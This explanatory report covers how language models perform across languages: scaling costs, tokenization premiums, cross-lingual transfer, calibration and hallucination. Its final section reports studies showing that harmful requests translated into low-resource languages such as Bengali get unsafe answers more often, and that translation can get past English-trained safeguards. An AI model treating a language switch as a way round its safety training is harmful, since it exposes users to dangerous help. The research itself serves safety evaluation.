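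To double the number of languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer has to multiply the number of parameters by 2^(φ/α) and the total amount of text by 2^(1 + ψ/β). Longpre and Ebrahimi give these factors as 1.18 and 1.66, so a model with a billion parameters would have to grow to 1.18 billion and train on 66% more text.

| | 10 languages | 20 languages | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
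| Parameters | 1 billion | 1.18 billion | × 1.18 |
| Tokens in all languages | 100 billion | 166 billion | × 1.66 |
| Tokens per language | 10 billion | 8.3 billion | × 0.83 |
| Computation for training | 1 unit | 1.96 units | × 1.96 |

The factors imply that α is about 0.46 and β about 0.15. The larger model lowers the first term by a factor of 1.18^0.46, or 1.08, which cancels the 8% increase from the extra languages. Each language now has 17% less text, which raises the second term by about 3% and offsets the reduction from transfer between languages. If the developer kept the model and the total amount of text the same, each language would get half as much text, and both terms would rise by about 8%.

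The calculation assumes that every language gets an equal share of training and has unlimited text. A model would have to train on all the Swahili in the collection almost eleven times to reach 8.3 billion tokens. The rule therefore works for adding Polish or Korean but is of little use for adding Wolof. It also predicts loss, and a small change in loss does not correspond to a known change in exam marks.

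Results differ on whether training on more languages in itself lowers performance. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* found that adding languages did not hurt English if the amount of English text stayed the same. It attributes the curse of multilinguality mainly to limited model capacity and to the quality and distribution of the text. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026), a study of very small models, found little evidence that learning a second language harms the first.

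*The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) found that adding languages reduced performance on one narrow task, turning informal spellings into standard ones. With twelve languages, performance fell by about 40% when the total amount of training text grew with each language, and by about 52% when the total was held fixed. More text reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it, which suggests that a model of fixed size lacks the capacity to handle that many languages as well.

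Performance also depends on which languages share a model. *Interference Matrix* (2025) describes tests in which Greek, Burmese and Dutch were each combined with languages that interfered with them either strongly or weakly. The models did worse with the strongly interfering languages. *ÜberWeb* (2026) argues that selecting text carefully also reduces interference, though its authors work for a company that sells this service.

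Together, these results suggest that "cannot" is too strong. Adding a language lowers a large model's performance only mildly, and a developer can offset the loss with more parameters if enough good text exists. Small models have less spare capacity, so the loss is harder to avoid.

### How the tokenizer cuts a sentence

Most tokenizers learn their list of tokens through byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair that most often occurs side by side in a sample of text, and adds that pair to the list as a new token. It then repeats this until the list is full. Churchill and Skiena (2026), in *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, illustrate it with the words "she shakes shoes". The procedure first joins "s" and "h", then joins a space to "sh", then joins "e" and "s". These three merges cut the phrase from 16 characters to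 9 tokens:

sh · e · ␣sh · a · k · es · ␣sh · o · es

Now give the finished tokenizer the Swahili for "she shakes shoes", *anatikisa viatu*. None of its merges occurs in that phrase, so every character remains a separate token:

a · n · a · t · i · k · i · s · a · ␣ · v · i · a · t · u

The Swahili phrase is one character shorter than the English but takes 15 tokens instead of 9. Real tokenizers make many thousands of merges, and some of them suit Swahili, but English dominates the text they learn from. Scripts with few merges fare even worse. Computers store each letter of the Amharic script as three bytes, so a tokenizer that works from bytes can use three tokens for one letter.

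Researchers call the ratio between the two counts the tokenization premium. A premium of 2 means the same content takes twice as many tokens as in English. In *Inherited Weights*, Câmara (2026) measured the premium on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Câmara founded a company that develops language models, but the texts and tokenizers are public, so others can repeat the count. The table compares two OpenAI tokenizers and shows how much English-equivalent text would fit into 128,000 tokens with the newer one.

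| Language | Premium, 2023 tokenizer | Premium, 2024 tokenizer | English-equivalent tokens in 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | 128,000 |
| Swahili | 1.98 | 1.42 | 90,000 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | 84,000 |
| Wolof | 1.98 | 1.77 | 72,000 |
| Tamil | 9.55 | 2.31 | 55,000 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | 41,000 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | 19,000 |

The newer tokenizer brought Hindi's premium close to Swahili's but left Amharic's much higher. *The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) reports that OpenAI also uses this tokenizer for the GPT-5 family. Yoruba has a high premium despite its Latin script, perhaps because its tone marks and the dots under some letters are rare in other languages. The exact premium depends on the text. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba with the same tokenizer, based on machine-translated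 programming lessons that kept some terms in English.

A token premium raises costs because companies charge by the token. At the price of $2.50 per million tokens that Roy and colleagues cite for GPT-4o, a document of 10,000 English tokens costs 2.5 cents to read. The same document in Amharic would take 67,600 tokens and cost about 17 cents. The extra tokens also fill up the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. A window of 128,000 tokens can hold twelve copies of the English document but only one of the Amharic version. A chatbot tutoring a student in Amharic would therefore lose the start of the conversation much sooner than it would in English.

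Even a small premium can grow in a long conversation. Serval simulated a French conversation with a premium of 1.41, in which each turn resends the whole history. Google charges twice as much per token for Gemini 3.1 Pro once the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. The French conversation passed that limit at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those points, each French turn cost 2.8 times as much as the same turn in English.

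Longer sequences also take longer to process. *The Script Tax* (2026) compared two ways of writing the same content. One produced about 3.4 times as many tokens, and the models processed it 16.5 times more slowly. In the attention step, where a model compares tokens with one another, the work can grow with the square of the sequence length, which would explain a slowdown of about 11.6 times. The rest probably came from how the test ran the models.

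Serval also found that much of the premium depends on the share of French in the tokenizer's training text. It varied only that share, keeping the number of tokens in the tokenizer and the volume of training text the same. With no French in the sample, French needed about 1.82 times as many tokens as English. With 25% French, the ratio fell to 1.17. Raising the share to 75% reduced the French token count by only another 2.3% and increased the English count by 3.8%. Part of the premium has nothing to do with the tokenizer, since the French translations of the news articles Serval used were 18% longer than the English.

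With enough training text, a model can learn a language well even if its tokenizer splits that language into many pieces, though the splitting makes the language slower and more expensive to process. Serval found that the tokenizer of Alibaba's Qwen3 models needs 4.56 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, but only 1.79 times as many for Wolof. The largest Qwen3 model still scored more than twice as high in Hindi as in Wolof on the exam questions of Xuan and colleagues, so the tokenizer doesn't explain the gap.

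### Reaching knowledge across languages

Much of a model's information about drug doses, for example, comes from English text. To answer a question about them in Yoruba, the model has to interpret the question, retrieve the fact and express it in Yoruba. The model converts each token into a long list of numbers, called a representation, which its layers change step by step. If a Yoruba question and its English translation produce similar representations, the later layers can use the same stored fact for both. If the representations differ too much, the model may fail in Yoruba even though it answers correctly in English.

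If a model gets a medical question wrong in Yoruba, a tester can ask the same question in English to check whether the model lacks the fact or only fails to retrieve it in Yoruba. If the English answer is right, the model needs better Yoruba, and more medical text in Yoruba may not be necessary. Huang and colleagues compared results item by item and found that two languages matched less often when one was low-resource, which suggests that models have only partial access in one language to what they learned in another.

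In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) report that none of the three models they tested performed best in English. This counts against the theory that models translate everything into English internally, since one would then expect English, which needs no translation, to do best. Zhang and colleagues argued for this theory about GPT-3.5, comparing it to a person who reaches a second language through the first. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues object that the argument relied heavily on data GPT-3.5 itself had generated.

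Scores can't settle the question, however. A model might use English-like representations and still find certain English sentences hard. Or it might use representations that belong to no particular language but look somewhat English because most of its training text was English. Hämmerl and colleagues saw models switch to English in their written reasoning, which fits both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers have to examine the representations themselves. A finding about GPT-3.5 also may not hold for models from 2026.

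### Languages that break the pattern

Training-data coverage alone does not determine how well a model does, since English, the best-covered language, does not come first on every test. Moskvina and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 on simple comprehension in twelve languages, using 40 short scenarios, each with a yes-or-no question. For example, after reading "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", the model has to say whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists who were native speakers adapted the items from English. In every language, each model took the test 40 times, answering each item three times per run, and 40 native speakers took it too.

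The table shows the share of correct answers in each language next to that language's share of Common Crawl pages, which comes from Burkert and colleagues. It covers the six languages that appear in both studies' figures above.

| Language | Share of pages | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 41.06% | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| German | 5.98% | 94% | 87% | 82% | 88% |
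| Japanese | 5.72% | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |
| Chinese | 4.99% | 97% | 89% | 86% | 73% |
| Spanish | 4.66% | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 95% | 77% | 79% | 74% |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored higher in Spanish than in English, although Spanish has about a ninth as many web pages. Both also scored higher in Italian than in English, and GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan, a much smaller language. English ranked sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. English was among Grok-3's five best languages, but the differences between those five were not statistically significant.

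The Japanese results are even harder to explain by training-data coverage. Japanese has far more pages than Arabic, but all three models did little better than guessing on the Japanese version, which people found easy.

The test is narrow, though. All the items are similar sentences of two joined clauses, so a model that handles that structure badly in one language loses marks throughout the test. The adapted sentences may also differ in difficulty for a model, and the human scores would not reveal this because they are all close to 100%. A low score on this test does not mean that a model will answer medical questions badly in Japanese.

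Moskvina and colleagues then looked for features that predict the scores. All three models did better in languages with vocabulary closer to Spanish. Closeness to English was associated with slightly higher scores for Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 and slightly lower scores for GPT-4o. But the team chose Spanish as a reference point because it had already scored well, so some advantage for related languages was likely. The analysis also treats thousands of answers as independent evidence, although it compares only twelve languages.

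The study did not directly test the effect of training text. It measured a language's size by its number of speakers, which is a poor guide to how much text exists, as Nepali and Finnish show. The number of speakers mattered more for languages with non-Latin scripts. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that tokenizers may suit some languages better than others, but they did not test this.

### Distance from English and amount of text

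In *What Determines Multilingual LLM Performance?*, a March 2026 conference paper that was not peer reviewed, Guo and Sasano compared two explanations for differences in model scores across 37 languages. One is the amount of text in a language, measured by the logarithm of its page count in Common Crawl. The other is syntactic distance, or how much a language's grammar differs from that of English. They tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on reading comprehension, MMLU-ProX, and translating English sentences into another language and back.

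The table shows the range of correlations across the six models. A correlation of 1 means that scores rise with the measure along a straight line, −1 means that they fall along a straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line relationship.

| Task | Amount of text | Syntactic distance from English | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 0.28 to 0.76 | −0.60 to −0.41 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
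| MMLU-ProX | 0.50 to 0.82 | −0.78 to −0.59 | 0.65 to 0.87 |
| Translation and back | 0.20 to 0.51 | −0.72 to −0.60 | 0.70 to 0.74 |

Languages with more text did better on every task, but the strength of the link varied widely. On MMLU-ProX, page counts account for a quarter of the differences between languages in one model and two thirds in another, as measured by squared correlation. Distance from English matters more on the translation task, which is unsurprising because every sentence starts and ends in English. Korean did worse than its page count would suggest, which Guo and Sasano attribute to its very different grammar.

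The combined measure looks better than it should because Guo and Sasano chose the mix of text and distance that correlated best with the same scores it was meant to explain. It therefore could not do worse than the better of the two alone. Guo and Sasano also included only languages with more than 0.1% of pages, which leaves out Nepali and other languages where too little text is most likely to be the main problem. A study that included them might find a stronger link between scores and the amount of text.

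Neither this study nor the one by Moskvina and colleagues can show what causes a high score. Page counts don't reflect filtering or post-training, and developers tend to do more post-training and testing in languages with large markets, many of which also have plenty of text. Experiments that control the training text, such as those by Longpre and colleagues, give better evidence of cause, but theirs used models much smaller than today's best and measured loss.

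Coverage is still useful for deciding which languages to test first, but using it to decide which ones to skip would be a mistake. Japanese has more web pages than Spanish, so it would have been skipped.

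## What is unpredictable about the failures

Models tend to do worse in languages with less training text, so the amount of text roughly predicts their average scores in a language. But a nurse in Chennai can't use it to tell whether a particular answer is right.

Knowing how well a model covers a language helps to forecast how many questions it will get wrong, but not which ones. The same question can also get different answers on different runs. A model's English score is a poor guide to how much worse it will do in another language. A wrong answer can be as fluent and as confidently worded as a right one.

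### The same question asked again

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Piratla, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (2025) that this variance explains most of the drop in accuracy when someone asks for a fact in a language other than the one it was written in.

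They call the language of the original text the source and any other language a target. One of their questions, "When was Kreeda Bharti established?", comes from a Wikipedia article that exists only in Hindi, so for this fact Hindi is the source and English is a target. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct year, 1992, when asked in Hindi, but often gets it wrong in Hebrew.

The wrong answers in Hebrew could arise in two ways. If the model can't connect the Hebrew question with what it learned from Hindi text, it has to guess, and there is no reason to expect its guesses to centre on 1992 (biased error). If the connection exists but is weak, the answers may scatter over several decades but still centre on 1992 (unbiased error). When the researchers plotted a hundred answers in each of several languages, the averages matched the Hindi answer.

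"Unbiased" only means that the target answers centre on the source answer. If the model gave the wrong year in Hindi, unbiased answers in Hebrew would scatter around that year.

Piratla and colleagues describe both kinds of error in one model. Each possible answer i has a score zᵢ, and a scale a sets how strongly the model favours high scores:

P(answer i) = e^(a × zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(a × zⱼ).

When the scale a is large, nearly every run gives the top-scoring answer, and as a shrinks, the runs spread over many answers. For a share π of questions, the scores are the same in the source and target languages but a is smaller in the target language, so the same answer scores highest but comes up less often. For the remaining 1 − π, the scores differ and another answer scores highest.

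Majority voting, which means asking the same question several times and keeping the most common answer, can tell these cases apart. The table shows how often the vote is right when a question has only two plausible answers and the runs are independent.

| Runs | Each run is right 70% of the time | Each run is right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |

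Voting favours whichever answer the model gives most often. It removes occasional errors when that answer is right, but makes an error more certain when it is wrong.

Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on two main test sets. ECLeKTic has questions about facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of twelve languages. The other is a version of MMLU that mixes five languages within a question and its answer options. On both, the average answers in source and target moved closer together as the number of runs grew, as expected if the errors are unbiased. After ten runs, the two averages were practically indistinguishable for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, and the preferred option matched for about 95% of the MMLU questions. The researchers take these figures as estimates of π.

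These percentages are shares of questions, including those a model answers equally well in both languages, rather than shares of errors. GPT-5 scored 64.6% in the source languages of ECLeKTic and 58.6% in the target languages. If 10% of questions were biased, they could produce the whole six-point gap.

Questions with a year as the answer give more direct evidence, because a program can check the answers exactly. With ten runs, the accuracy gap on these questions was no longer statistically significant for three of the four models shown. Some of the apparent bias also came from bad translations, such as a Chinese version of a question that called the "Rock Basement" festival "Rock Cellar".

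### How much confidence carries over

The model also predicts which facts will survive a change of language. Confidence here means the probability that a run gives the most common answer, which is different from how sure a model says it is. Let c be the confidence in the source language, m the number of possible answers, and ρ (rho) the target scale divided by the source scale, a number between 0 and 1. If the error is unbiased, then

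target confidence ≥ 1 ÷ [1 + (m − 1)^(1 − ρ) × ((1 − c) ÷ c)^ρ].

With ten possible answers and an illustrative ρ of 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ [1 + 3 × √((1 − c) ÷ c)]. When c is 0.9, the square root is 1/3, so the floor is 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.50. The model reaches this floor when the nine other answers are equally likely. If one other answer takes all the remaining probability, target confidence is higher.

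| Source confidence | Floor in the target language | With a single rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

A fact that the model gives almost every time in Hindi will still come up in most Hebrew runs. A fact it gives in 60% of Hindi runs may come up in fewer than a third of Hebrew runs. It would still be the most common Hebrew answer, since each alternative would come up only about 8% of the time, but a person who asks once would probably get a different answer. In the experiments, answers in the source and target languages agreed more often when the model was more confident in the source language.

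Turning off the randomness does not solve the problem. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most likely token, Gemini answered the Kreeda Bharti question with 1986 on every run, while its answers at the default setting averaged 1991.7. It also dated the draining of Lake Fucino in Italy to 1870 every time, but the correct year is 1878. A tester who repeats a question at temperature zero could mistake a consistent error for a reliable answer.

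Piratla and colleagues also tried putting a question and five translations of it into a single prompt. The share of questions answered correctly in both the source and target languages rose from 40.2% to 45.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But between Hebrew and Indonesian, which represented low-resource languages in this comparison, the method lowered GPT-5's score from 46.6% to 31.0%. It relied on translations from the test set, which an ordinary user would not have.

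Neither main test set includes a language with as little text as Yoruba or Wolof. Hebrew and Indonesian are in the middle of Joshi and colleagues' classes, and the five languages in the MMLU set are English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. Piratla and colleagues say that their analysis may apply only to languages well represented in training, and they do not know why answers vary more in the target language. In Wolof, a model may fail to understand the question, and voting would not help.

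### What an English score leaves out

Two models with the same score in English can score very differently in another language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. A decision model gives a probability for each of several options, which other software uses to, say, send a customer's request to the right department. Developers make one by further training an existing language model, called the base. This table groups the models by base and leaves out two that combine Gemma and Qwen.

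| Base | Models | English accuracy | Points lost in Tamil | Points lost in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 13 | 89.2% | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8 | 89.2% | 15.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2 | 88.7% | 4.6 | 9.1 |

All eight Qwen3.8 models lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while no other finished model lost more than 5.7, so someone who had tested one Qwen3.8 model could have guessed how the others would do. But the base model does not always predict how the finished models will perform. Qwen3.5 lost 16.3 points in Tamil before decision training, far more than the two finished models built on it. Du and colleagues could not reproduce this smaller loss with their own training, and the developers have not disclosed their exact training data.

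Developers who check only English scores can also miss damage done by further training. After further training on English data for four new tasks, Qwen3.8's accuracy on Tamil mathematics rose from 55.7% to 84.3%, but its accuracy at judging whether a Tamil passage was relevant to a query fell from 93.7% to 67.0%. The English result stayed within three points.

Model rankings carry over between languages better than the size of the loss does. Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between a model's place on an English leaderboard and its accuracy across the 14 languages. The model in 17th place on the leaderboard came first in their tests, and the one in second place came 13th, though the leaderboard and the tests also used different tasks. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a test of regional knowledge, reports strong agreement between overall and single-language rankings, but GPT-5.5, which came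 first overall when the questions were in English, did not come first for 63 of the 91 languages. Some of those changes may be trivial, since the winner can easily change when models are nearly tied.

The agreement also depends on what a test covers. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compared 29 models and found that their rankings on translated MMLU questions were almost the same across languages, with agreement of 0.91 to 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Rankings on the Swedish translation agreed much less, at 0.51, with rankings on a native test of facts about Sweden. For Basque, *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports no significant correlation between models' average scores on English benchmarks and which models people preferred when using them in Basque. Average scores on Basque benchmarks correlated with those preferences at above 0.80.

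Even a direct measurement of the loss depends on who translated the questions. Du and colleagues tested models on the same questions translated by humans and by a language model. The models scored higher on the language model's translations in all 23 comparisons, though the difference was statistically significant in only 12. In Tamil reading comprehension, the gap from English was 15.3 points with the human translations and 6.2 with the language model's. A language model also translated MMLU-ProX, so the gaps Xuan and colleagues measured on that benchmark may be too small.

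### Which questions fail

Suppose a developer correctly forecasts that a model will answer 80% of questions in Tamil correctly. Out of 1,000 questions, the model will get about 200 wrong, but the forecast gives every question the same 80% chance of a correct answer. A reviewer with time to check only 100 answers could not use the forecast to choose which ones.

The type of task helps somewhat in predicting failures. Du and colleagues measured how the loss of accuracy varied across models, languages and 19 sets of matching questions. The question set accounted for 24% of the variation and the language for 13%. The particular combination of the two accounted for another 35%, so knowing how hard a task is and how weak models are in a language still leaves much of the variation unexplained. For instance, accuracy at recognising toxic text fell by 37 points in Swahili, while accuracy at sorting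 texts by topic showed almost no loss on average across the languages. Part of the 35% is probably chance, because each combination had at most 100 questions.

How well a question's difficulty in one language predicts its difficulty in another depends on the subject. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) uses a method from educational testing to estimate how hard a question is, based on which models answer it correctly. In MMLU, the order of difficulty was more stable across languages for science questions than for other subjects. English results are therefore a better guide to which translated questions models will find hard in physics than in, for example, history.

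Within a subject, names cause many of the failures. When Piratla and colleagues replaced only the names in target-language questions with their source-language forms, two Gemini 2.0 models recovered 60–70% of the accuracy they had lost on ECLeKTic. The researchers found little relationship between how rarely a name appears in other languages and whether models fail on it. Models correctly answered a question about a goddess and the Indian site of Pavagadh in almost every language, although the name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

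### Confidence as a warning sign

Unpredictable errors would be easier to manage if a model were less confident when it was wrong. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

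where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 of them right, which is 75%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The first group is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the error is 0.6 × 15, or 9 points.

*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. These are five of them, tested on exam questions in 15 languages.

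| Model family | Calibration error in English | Average in 14 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3 | 12.1 | 13.7 |
| Aya | 20.7 | 26.8 |
| Olmo 3 | 28.7 | 27.2 |

Most models were worse calibrated outside English. On a reading test in more than 100 languages, Llama 3's confidence tended to be more accurate in languages with a larger share of Common Crawl. The exam questions showed large exceptions, with a calibration error of 25.8 points in German and only 8.2 in Yoruba. The model was still unreliable in Yoruba, where it answered only 27.4% of the four-option questions correctly. Its calibration error was low there because its confidence was also low.

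The direction of the error also varies. Llama 3 was underconfident outside English, while Aya, a family built for many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Zhou and colleagues got better estimates by reading confidence from layers shortly before the last. Choosing those layers separately for each language reduced Llama 3's average error from 22.4 to 6.0 points. Their method needs test data in each language and access to the model's internals, which customers of commercial models usually don't have.

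Errors in a model's confidence matter most when software acts on that confidence. In tests by Du and colleagues, accuracy outside English fell by an average of 3.5 points, but confidence fell by only 1.8. They set a confidence threshold so that 95% of accepted English answers were right, and the rest went to a person for review. In Tamil, the same threshold doubled the share of errors among accepted answers, from 5% to 10%. Setting a new threshold with 500 labelled examples per language brought accuracy among accepted answers back to almost 95% on average. But restoring 95% in Tamil meant accepting only 60% of answers, compared with 85% in English.

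Chatbot users don't see these probabilities and can only ask the model how sure it is. *Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) tested this approach with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in English and Marathi, an Indian language. Each model estimated its chance of being right before and after answering. The table shows the calibration error of the first estimate, in points.

| Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
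|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 19.5 | 7.1 |
| The same trivia in Marathi | 20.5 | 12.2 |
| Local facts from Marathi news | 42.1 | 37.8 |

Translation alone made little difference for GPT-5.4 and somewhat more for Claude. Both did far worse on local facts, where their first estimates were hardly better than chance at predicting which questions they would get right. Estimates made after answering were better, with errors of 28.7 and 25.5 points. The local set has only 201 questions and differs from the trivia in other ways, so Kale does not attribute the whole difference to local knowledge.

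Reviewers also sorted 200 wrong answers from the study by cause. Answers with invented facts had the highest average confidence, 84% before answering and 76% after. This is partly because the reviewers' definition of this category included a confident manner.

Models may tend to report high confidence whatever the text. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models rated how difficult texts were to read and gave their confidence on a scale from 1 to 9. Their confidence rarely fell below 7, even for Greek textbooks, whose difficulty they judged badly. It was slightly lower on average for non-English texts, but the difference was too small to warn a user about the Greek results.

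Post-training may contribute to this. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions made them overconfident in low-resource languages that the training did not include, without making them more accurate.

### Whether hallucination follows coverage

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or has no support in its sources. Readers can't rely on awkward wording to spot one. For *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) had GPT-4 plant errors in answers in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. Reviewers judged that about 40% of the errors they marked were likely or very likely to fool a reader. GPT-4 writes all five languages well. In a language it writes less well, such as Wolof, bad grammar might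 give more warning, but a reader could not tell from it which facts were wrong.

The same study estimated hallucination rates for 11 open models, with up to 9 billion parameters, in 30 languages. The researchers took articles from each language's Wikipedia, had GPT-4 write questions about them, and ran a detector over the models' answers. They then corrected for the detector's own mistakes:

hallucination rate = (P × H) ÷ (R × N).

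H is the number of tokens the detector flags, and N is the total number of tokens in the answers. P is the share of flagged tokens that are hallucinated, and R is the share of hallucinated tokens that the detector finds. If the detector flags 1,000 of 10,000 tokens, P is 0.6 and R is 0.75, then the estimated hallucination rate is 8%.

Across 30 languages, Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found no correlation between a language's hallucination rate and its share of Common Crawl or its number of Wikipedia articles. Sindhi, with about 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8% of tokens, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Models wrote longer answers in languages they handled better, so those answers contained more false material in total. At a rate of 8%, a 300-token answer has 24 hallucinated tokens, compared with 8 in a 100-token answer.

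Other studies did find a link between hallucination and a language's resources. Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024), in *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, compared generated biographies in 19 languages with Wikipedia and found differences in hallucination, especially between high- and low-resource languages. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, tested five models in English, Danish, German and Icelandic and found consistently higher hallucination rates in the languages with fewer resources, particularly Icelandic. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, up to 60% of answers contained at least one hallucination.

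The low hallucination rate for Sindhi is weak evidence that models are reliable in it. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues trained their detector on machine-translated examples and had human labels for only five languages. For Sindhi, they instead estimated the detector's accuracy from errors that GPT-4 had inserted. The questions also differed between languages, and the Sindhi ones may have been easier. A short, vague answer can have a low hallucination rate because it contains few specific claims, and the study did not measure whether answers included the facts a user needed.

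## Why safety behaviour changes with the language

A model can fail at safety by giving harmful help, such as explaining in Bengali how to make a poison, or by refusing harmless requests, such as a parent's question in Bengali about which cleaning products are poisonous to toddlers. A test that contains only harmful requests detects only the first failure, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

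Safety may carry over to other languages less well than capability because models learn the two at different stages. They learn languages mostly in pretraining, but learn to refuse mostly in post-training, where developers work mainly in English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies published between 2021 and 2025. It cites an earlier survey by Röttger and colleagues, in which 78.5% of safety datasets were only in English. Among the datasets in the 2026 review, 22 included Chinese, but only one included Burmese and only one included Tagalog. About 90% covered at least one language from Joshi and colleagues' best-resourced class, and 8% covered at least one from the class with almost no data. A model can therefore learn enough Burmese to explain something dangerous without seeing a refusal in Burmese.

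Harms also differ by culture. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes a case in Hausa, a major West African language, in which the open model GPT-OSS-20B presented toxic local products as safe for people. English safety data are unlikely to mention those products, so even perfect transfer from English would not have taught the model to warn about them.

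The same review covers evidence that training a model on a new language can weaken its safety behaviour, even if all the new text is harmless. Developers who adapt an English model for Hausa speakers would need to retest its refusals in both English and Hausa. Lemofouet and colleagues also report that translated requests have sometimes got past safeguards that worked in English.

### Harmful answers without an attack

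The best-known early measurement comes from Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They collected 315 harmful requests in English, had native speakers translate them into nine languages, and sent them to ChatGPT and GPT-4 without adding wording to bypass the safeguards. The table shows the share of unsafe answers, with languages grouped by their share of Common Crawl.

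| Languages | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

Both models gave unsafe answers about three times as often in the low-resource languages as in the high-resource ones. Deng and colleagues call this the "unintentional" scenario, because a person would get weaker protection simply by writing in their own language. The requests were all harmful, so the result shows how often the models failed when asked for something harmful, but not how much the risk in everyday conversations differs between languages.

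Bengali accounts for much of the pattern. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.25% of the requests in Bengali, but to an average of about 8.3% of those in Swahili and Javanese, which is lower than its average for Arabic, Korean and Thai. So even in 2023, the amount of text in a language was only a rough guide to how safely a model behaved in it.

### Separating the causes of an unsafe answer

A model may give an unsafe answer in Bengali because it is unsafe in every language, because the request is unusually hard to handle, or because translation changed the request's meaning. The percentage of unsafe answers alone does not distinguish between these causes. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, May 2026), a Stanford study, tried to separate them using the requests that Deng and colleagues had collected.

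The study tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, using different settings for how randomly a model picks words, which made 61 configurations in total. Each configuration answered all 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, producing about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Its verdicts of safe or unsafe agreed with those of two human reviewers on 93% to 97% of a sample of 300, though AI graders do make mistakes.

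The researchers borrowed their method from educational testing, where a pupil's chance of answering a question correctly depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the model takes the place of the pupil, and a safe answer counts as correct:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]).

The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when x is zero and approaches 100% as x grows.

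| Symbol | Meaning | In English |
|---|---|---|
| θ (theta) | How safely the model behaves in general | Same as in other languages |
| δ (delta) | How much safer this model is in this language than its general level suggests | 0 |
| β (beta) | How hard the request is to handle safely | Estimated from English answers |
| γ (gamma) | How much harder the language makes every request, for every model | 0 |
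| τ (tau) | How much harder this language makes this particular request | 0 |
| α (alpha) | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | Same as in other languages |

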